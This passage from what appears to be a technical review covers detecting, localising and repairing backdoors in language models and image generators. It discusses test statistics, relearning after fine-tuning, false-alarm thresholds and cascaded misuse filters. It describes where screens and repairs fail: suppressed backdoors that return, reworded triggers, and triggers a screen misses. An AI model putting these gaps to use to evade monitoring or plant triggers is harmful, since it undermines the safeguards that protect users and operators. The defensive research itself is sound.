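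A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knows the trigger can also block it or train the model to ignore it. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues had more success, with steering vectors that made about 80% of backdoored responses safe. They also learned a mapping between the activations of two models, and 96% of the steering vectors still worked after transfer from one to the other. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* extends the transfer to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A defender could save compute by finding a vector on a small model and reusing it on a larger one. But a repair that leaves a fifth of the backdoored responses unsafe is not good enough for an agent that runs commands.

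### How many tests a repair needs

A repaired model that passes every test may still have a working backdoor. Suppose that the trigger still works with probability p, and that the defender runs n independent tests and sees no successes. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest p that the tests leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The table applies this to image generators, using 3.2 seconds per image.

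| Triggered prompts with no success | Attack success could still be as high as | Time to generate the images |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 38 seconds |
| 100 | 3% | 5 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 16 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 53 minutes |

Testing can take longer than the repair. TNC-Detox trains for three minutes, but showing that the attack's success rate is below 1% takes 16 minutes. Wang and colleagues tested 100 prompts per trigger, too few to rule out a 3% success rate even for the triggers that ReFACT seemed to erase completely. Whether 3% is acceptable depends on the use. An occasional prank image may do little harm, but at that rate an attacker who can attack an agent 32 times would have a 62% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

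The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Fu and Gao made 1,000 triggered requests by combining 50 instructions with 20 phrases. They report an upper limit of 0.38%, slightly above the table's figure because they used a two-sided interval. If the backdoor tends to work on all versions of an instruction or none, the test is closer to 50 independent trials, and the limit is closer to 6%.

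### Reworded triggers and hidden damage

A repair may disable only the exact trigger that the defender found, so the tests should include fragments of the trigger, reworded versions, repeated copies and different positions. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes a test of TNC-Detox with up to five copies of the trigger in one prompt. The attack's success rate stayed at or near zero, and was about 0.1% with five copies.

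Before testing a repaired model, the defender should run the same prompts on the unrepaired one. In Fu and Gao's smallest model, 20 variations on the trigger activated the backdoor 60% of the time. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the exact trigger worked every time, but the variations worked only 13% of the time. A defender who had recovered only a rough version of the trigger would therefore rarely activate the larger model's backdoor even without a repair, and could mistake that for a successful repair.

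Results also depend on the precision at which the model's weights are stored, which services often lower to save memory. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the variations worked 7% of the time at 16-bit precision and 34% at 4-bit, so a test at one precision does not reliably predict the result at the other.

Tests for lost ability should use tasks similar to the model's real work. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, because a model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. The defender should also measure how often the model refuses ordinary requests, since clean fine-tuning increased these refusals in the DeepSeek model. The success score should count reworded versions of the target, such as the refusals that remained after Yu and colleagues' method switched off attention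 heads.

### Backdoors that return after fine-tuning

Passing all these tests shows that the trigger doesn't work now, but parts of the backdoor may remain in the weights. Fu and Gao looked for them by fine-tuning repaired models on five poisoned examples. They tested each model on 12 triggered prompts after every epoch (one full pass through the examples).

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After one epoch | After two epochs |
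|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Gao's five-second edit | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA-Patch | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Li and Kim's edit, two versions | 0% | 92–97% | 100% |
| Base model, never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Six directions removed from both A and B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same, with parts of a clean adapter added | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples | 0% | 0% | 42% |

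The repaired models relearned the backdoor in one epoch, while the base model needed two. The edit had removed the strongest direction of the trigger's effect, but about 58% of the effect's size remained in weaker directions. When Fu and Gao removed more directions, relearning slowed, and once only 12% of the effect was left, the repaired model relearned the backdoor no faster than the base model.

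The more thorough repair removes six of these adapters' eight directions, which leaves little of the original. Fu and Gao replaced the removed directions with ones from a clean adapter, which lowered perplexity to 6.5 and made the backdoor harder to relearn. But a defender who has a clean adapter for the same task could use that one instead.

How much the rebound matters depends on who controls later training. The rebound requires new poisoned examples, and two epochs of training on five of them backdoored even the clean base model. The remnants may be harmless if a service never fine-tunes the model again, but they make a weak poisoning attack more likely to succeed if it regularly trains on customer data.

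Research on unlearning, which tries to make models forget dangerous knowledge, has run into the same problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide this knowledge rather than remove it.

A service that continues to train a repaired model should therefore repeat the trigger tests after every round of fine-tuning. Before that training starts, it can check for remnants of the backdoor by training copies of the repaired model and a clean base model on the same few poisoned examples. If the repaired copy relearns the backdoor much faster than the clean copy learns it, the repair has only suppressed the backdoor.

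## Adding up the cost and setting the threshold

Screening runs on every request, localisation only on the requests that screening flags, and repair once per backdoor. The average cost of the defence per request is therefore

C = s + ql + R/N,

where s is the cost of screening one request, q the share of requests that the screen flags, l the cost of one localisation, R the cost of a repair and its tests, and N the number of requests that share this cost. The flagged share is

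q = πr + (1 − π)f,

where π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. When triggers are rare, q is almost equal to f, so the cost of localisation depends mainly on how often the screen flags clean requests.

### The time each stage takes

In T2IShield, Wang and colleagues timed every stage on one type of graphics card, an RTX 3080, and averaged the results over 100 samples.

| Stage | Time | Runs on |
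|---|---|---|
| Generating an image | 14.03 s | Every prompt |
| Screening with FTT | 0.009 s | Every prompt |
| Screening with CDA | 0.036 s | Every prompt |
| Localisation with CLIP | 39.4 s | Every flagged prompt |
| Repair with UCE | 5.4 s | Every confirmed trigger |
| Repair with ReFACT | 62.8 s | Every confirmed trigger |

Screening adds about 0.06% to the generation time with FTT and 0.25% with CDA. Localisation takes as long, on average, as generating 2.8 images. A completed search of a 16-token prompt needs at least four images, so the average probably includes shorter prompts or searches that stopped early. Finding a real trigger in a 16-token prompt would take one to two minutes on this card.

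Repair adds almost no time per request in a busy service. A ReFACT repair followed by a test on 300 images takes about 71 minutes, nearly all of it for the test. Spread over a million images, this is 0.004 seconds per image. For someone who wants only 100 images, it is 43 seconds per image, three times the generation time, so discarding the model makes more sense. The repair and its test take less than 1% of total generation time once the model has generated about 30,000 images.

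### Does the total stay under control?

Wang and colleagues argue that the total overhead is "well controlled" because screening leaves only a small subset of prompts for the slow stages. This is true only if the screen flags few clean prompts. Localisation takes more total time than FTT once FTT flags more than one prompt in 4,400, and it adds 10% to the generation time when FTT flags 3.6% of them.

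The T2IShield paper gives precision and recall but no false positive rates. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, precision is P = r/(r + f), which rearranges to

f = r(1 − P)/P.

The next table applies this formula to the published figures. The last column assumes that every false alarm ends after two images (28 seconds), the shortest possible search.

| Screen and attack | False positive rate | Localisation per clean prompt, at 39.4 s | At 28 s |
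|---|---|---|---|
| FTT, Rickrolling | 7.9% | 3.1 s | 2.2 s |
| FTT, VillanDiffusion | 49.1% | 19.3 s | 13.8 s |
| CDA, Rickrolling | 3.0% | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |
| CDA, VillanDiffusion | 23.5% | 9.2 s | 6.6 s |

With FTT on the VillanDiffusion models, localisation would take longer than generating the images. Even if every false alarm ended after two images, localisation would almost double the service's work. CDA on the Rickrolling models comes closest to supporting the claim, with localisation adding about 8% to the generation time.

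FTT used the same threshold for both attacks. The false positive rates probably differ because the two attacks change how the model processes clean prompts. An operator therefore cannot rely on a published rate and has to measure the rate on the model the service runs.

### A million prompts with ten triggers

Real traffic would contain far fewer triggers than these balanced tests. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, ten of which contain a trigger, and its screen catches all ten. Generating the images takes about 3,900 GPU-hours on the RTX 3080, and screening with FTT takes 2.5.

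| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Localisation, GPU-hours | Compared with generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% | 1.2 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99% | 11 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99.9% | 109 | 2.8% |
| 7.9% | 79,000 | 99.99% | 867 | 22% |
| 49.1% | 491,000 | 99.998% | 5,372 | 138% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the computing cost is negligible, even though about 99% of the alarms are false. The other effects of false alarms matter more. The service would withhold 1,000 legitimate images, at least until localisation cleared them. If an employee spent a minute on each alarm, the review would take 17 hours, longer than the localisation itself.

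Security researchers have known about this problem since 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection, which is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. In the example above, the false positive rate would have to be 0.001% for half of the alarms to be real. To show with 95% confidence that a screen's rate is that low, an operator would need to run about 300,000 clean prompts without a false alarm.

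If all ten triggered prompts use the same backdoor, the operator can stop searching after finding one trigger and start the repair. Searching the 1,010 flagged prompts in random order, the operator would reach the first triggered one after about 92 searches on average, which takes one hour instead of 11. Starting with the prompts that have the most suspicious scores should be faster still. But if the model has no backdoor, the operator will never find a trigger, so they need to set a limit on the number of searches in advance.

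Localisation would also fail to filter out some false alarms. At the error rate estimated from its F1 score, 1,000 false alarms would produce about 140 false triggers. Erasing all of these with ReFACT would take only two and a half hours, but it would change how the model handles up to 140 ordinary words.

### Choosing how much to flag

A stricter threshold reduces the computation spent on localisation but misses more triggers. In T2IShield's tests, when Wang and colleagues set FTT's threshold using Rickrolling prompts alone, its recall on VillanDiffusion fell from 95.8% to 71.0%. The false positive rate, calculated as before, fell from 49% to 11%.

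In the million-prompt example, the stricter threshold would miss two or three more of the ten triggered prompts and save about 4,150 GPU-hours of localisation. The looser threshold therefore uses about 1,700 GPU-hours for each additional triggered prompt it catches, which few services would accept to prevent a prank image.

More generally, an operator can choose the threshold that minimises

(1 − π)fa + π(1 − r)h,

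where a is the cost of a false alarm and h is the harm from a missed trigger. With ten triggers in a million prompts, an extra percentage point of false positives means 10,000 more false alarms, while an extra ten percentage points of recall means one more trigger caught. Accepting both is worthwhile only if a missed trigger does more harm than 10,000 false alarms. That might be true for an agent that runs commands.

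The right threshold also depends on the purpose of the screen. Blocking every attack requires high recall on each request, while discovering that the model has a backdoor requires catching only one triggered request. If each of ten attempts has an independent 20% chance of detection, the screen catches at least one 89% of the time. A service could therefore start with a strict threshold and loosen it after confirming a backdoor, to block further attacks until the repair is finished. This works only if the screen can detect the attack at all. FTT caught fewer than 1% of prompts with IBA's sentence-structure trigger, so it would probably miss all ten attempts.

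### Setting the threshold from clean prompts

An operator who has no triggered examples can still measure how clean prompts score. Zhai and colleagues set NaviT2I's threshold at k = 1.2 standard deviations above the mean clean score, which would flag about 11.5% of clean prompts if the scores were normally distributed. Running T2IShield's localisation method on all those flagged prompts would add 4.5 seconds per clean prompt, or 32% of the generation time.

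Raising k reduces false alarms, but how much depends on the shape of the distribution. For any distribution, Cantelli's inequality limits the share above the threshold to 1/(1 + k²) if the operator knows the mean and standard deviation exactly.

| k | Clean prompts flagged if scores are normal | Highest possible share for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11.5% | 41% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 10% |
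| 3.7 | 0.01% | 7% |

NaviT2I's score depends on the largest value among a prompt's words, and such maxima often have a long upper tail. Setting k = 3 could therefore flag far more than the 0.13% of clean prompts that a normal curve predicts, so the operator should count how many clean prompts exceed the threshold.

At k = 1.2, the normal estimate agrees fairly well with an outside test. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured NaviT2I's false positive rate against eight backdoors and found a range of 4% to 18%, with an average of 9.3%. T2IShield averaged 45% in the same test. The percentages suggest that each rate comes from only about 50 clean prompts, so the individual figures are rough.

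NDDL, a newer detector introduced in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses the same kind of threshold. It trains a small network to predict how attention, noise and the half-finished image change from step to step on clean prompts, then flags a prompt when the prediction errors are unusually large. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 99% across five attacks, compared with 79.8% to 96.3% for NaviT2I.

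Even a detector with 99% accuracy can produce many false alarms. On a balanced test, 99% accuracy means the miss rate and the false positive rate add up to 2%. If both are 1%, the service in the earlier example would have 10,000 false alarms and only ten triggered prompts.

More accurate localisation also needs a stricter screen if each search takes more computation, as it does with NDDL. NDDL replaces each word with several neutral words and measures how far the anomaly score falls. It recovered the exact trigger in 89% to 99% of triggered prompts, compared with 74% to 89% for T2IShield's binary search. But one search would take 2,400 denoising steps, assuming five substitutes for each of 16 tokens and 30 steps per attempt. That is as many steps as generating 48 images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, these searches would add about 5% to the service's generation time, compared with 0.3%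 for the binary search.

### Guaranteeing a limit on false alarms

The operator can also set a limit on the false positive rate without assuming any particular distribution. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, do this with conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new score against scores from known clean data. They choose the threshold λ so that

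F(λ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where F(λ) is the share of n clean samples that score at or below λ, α is the highest acceptable false positive rate, and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The square root is a safety margin for the limited number of samples.

The formula works only if α is larger than this margin. With 1,000 clean samples and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3%, so the method cannot guarantee a false positive rate below that. Guaranteeing a limit of 1% would take about 18,400 samples, and a limit of 0.1% would take about 1.8 million.

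A simpler calculation needs far fewer clean prompts. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among n clean prompts, the false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by the same rule used for testing a repair. Keeping the rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean prompts.

However, one unusual clean prompt can push the threshold so high that the screen misses most triggers. More clean prompts allow a lower threshold. With 10,000, the operator can set it at the fifth-highest score and still have over 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%.

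Both calculations limit only false alarms. Xian and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without assumptions about the attacker's triggered inputs, which are unknown. They tested the method on image and text classifiers, although the mathematics applies to any continuous score.

### When the clean data changes

The guarantee also assumes that future clean requests resemble the samples used to set the threshold. If they don't, the detector can flag far more of them than expected. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and set the thresholds on short prompts. One probe flagged 1.1% of harmless short coding prompts but 82% of harmless prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens.

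That probe uses the highest score among all tokens, so a long prompt has more chances to produce a high score. The team's chosen design averages scores over short stretches of text before taking the maximum. It flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones. A backdoor screen that looks for one suspicious word could have the same problem, so an operator should measure false alarms separately for short and long prompts.

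Scans of whole models need recalibrating too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a scan that compares a statistic of the model's weights with the highest value found in clean models. The scan takes less work than identifying the trigger, and it detected every backdoor in the study. But it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to the typical size in clean models removed both false alarms, and the scan still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test.

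### Adding a middle test

A third test between screening and localisation can clear many false alarms at a lower cost. The average cost then becomes

C = s + q₁m + q₂l + R/N,

where q₁ is the share of requests that the screen flags, m is the cost of the middle test, and q₂ is the share that goes on to localisation. If the middle test passes on a fraction p of the requests it receives, it saves computing whenever m is less than (1 − p)l.

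NaviT2I could serve as a middle test after FTT. Its roughly seven denoising steps would take about 2 seconds on the RTX 3080. Suppose it sends 11.5% of FTT's false alarms on to the next test, the same share as for clean prompts in general. The defence would then take about 0.5 seconds per clean prompt instead of 3.1 on the Rickrolling models, and 3.2 seconds instead of 19.3 on the VillanDiffusion models.

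The actual saving could be smaller, because the two tests may misclassify the same prompts. The middle test also misses some triggers. NaviT2I caught 94% of Rickrolling prompts in the *BlackMirror* study. If NaviT2I and FTT, which caught 97.8%, miss prompts independently, about 92% would be caught by both.

In BlackMirror, adding a second check cut the average false positive rate from 93% to 15%. The first check uses a vision-language model to list the objects in the image, then compares the list with the prompt. Missing or unexpected objects are suspicious, but clean images often have these mismatches too. The second check removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five new images, and tests whether the mismatch persists.

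BlackMirror's check is too slow to save computing as a middle test, because five images would take 70 seconds on the RTX 3080, longer than T2IShield's average localisation. A false positive rate of 15% is still too high for live traffic. Li and colleagues write that the rate stayed below 5% for attacks that replace objects, but their results include 14% for BadT2I and 10% for EvilEdit.

### Savings in deployed misuse filters

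The best measurements of such savings come from a different task, blocking requests for dangerous information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The next table compares a single classifier that reads everything with two cascades, which are series of tests that each use more computation than the last. Computation is shown relative to the previous generation of filters, which is set at 100.

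| System | Traffic reaching the second test | Relative cost | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier reads everything | – | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | About 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

These figures fit the cost formula. In the first cascade, the small classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one. If 10% of the traffic goes on to the larger classifier, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running that classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of this total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Replacing it with a probe that costs almost nothing, and passing 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, reduces the total from 0.43 to 0.055. That is about an eightfold reduction, which matches the measured one.

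The cascade accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. Newer models and faster software alone cut the cost of the larger classifier to a third, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, Anthropic estimates that the probe-based system adds roughly 1% to the computing for its Claude models. The first version of the filters added 23.7%.

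The savings did not visibly weaken the protection. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to break the probe-based system, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the first cascade. With so few vulnerabilities found, the difference in rates could be due to chance.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system accepts a request if the probe's score is low, rejects it if the score is high, and sends only the cases in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In choosing the thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The system made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

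*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) extends the idea to a series of increasingly complex probes, run in order until one gives a high-confidence prediction. This often matched the full probe's accuracy while using little more compute than a linear probe.

Backdoor defences may save less than misuse filters do. Developers of misuse filters can write examples of the requests they want to block, but defenders usually have no examples of an unknown trigger. The second stage also takes much more compute for image generators. If T2IShield flagged 5.5% of prompts, as Anthropic's probe does, localisation would add 15% to generation time.

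### The largest cost at each point

Some screens take so long to run that false alarms hardly affect the total time. UFID adds at least 150 denoising steps to each request. On the RTX 3080, that would take about 42 seconds, longer than T2IShield's average localisation, so it would be faster to skip the screen and localise every prompt.

The same can happen with language models. BEAT adds about 610 tokens to a 1,000-token request. Locating a trigger with gradients takes at most as much computing as processing 3,000 tokens, so even if BEAT flagged 8% of requests, localisation would add at most 240 tokens per request on average. If a linear probe, which adds almost no computing, replaced BEAT, localisation would account for nearly all the added computing.

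The final table combines these results with the costs of screening training data and scanning models.

| Situation | Largest cost | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Training, no backdoor found | The large model that judges flagged documents | 1.7% of training, out of 2.1% for all screening |
| Training, backdoor found afterwards | Retraining from scratch | Another 100% of training |
| Before deployment, scanning a language model | Searching for the trigger, if the defender needs it | Up to 23 hours, against 4 to 95 minutes for a BAIT scan |
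| Before deployment, checking adapters by their weights | Training adapters to calibrate the check | Hundreds of adapters per base model |
| Before deployment, repairing an image generator | Testing the repair | 70 minutes for 300 images on an RTX 3080, against about one minute for ReFACT |
| In use, images, screening with T2IShield | Localising false alarms | 0.3% of generation at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 138% at 49% |
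| In use, images, screening with UFID | Screening | At least three times the cost of generation |
| In use, text, screening with a linear probe | Localising false alarms | Up to 3% of the request's tokens at a false positive rate of 1% |
| In use, text, screening with BEAT | Screening | 61% of the request's tokens |
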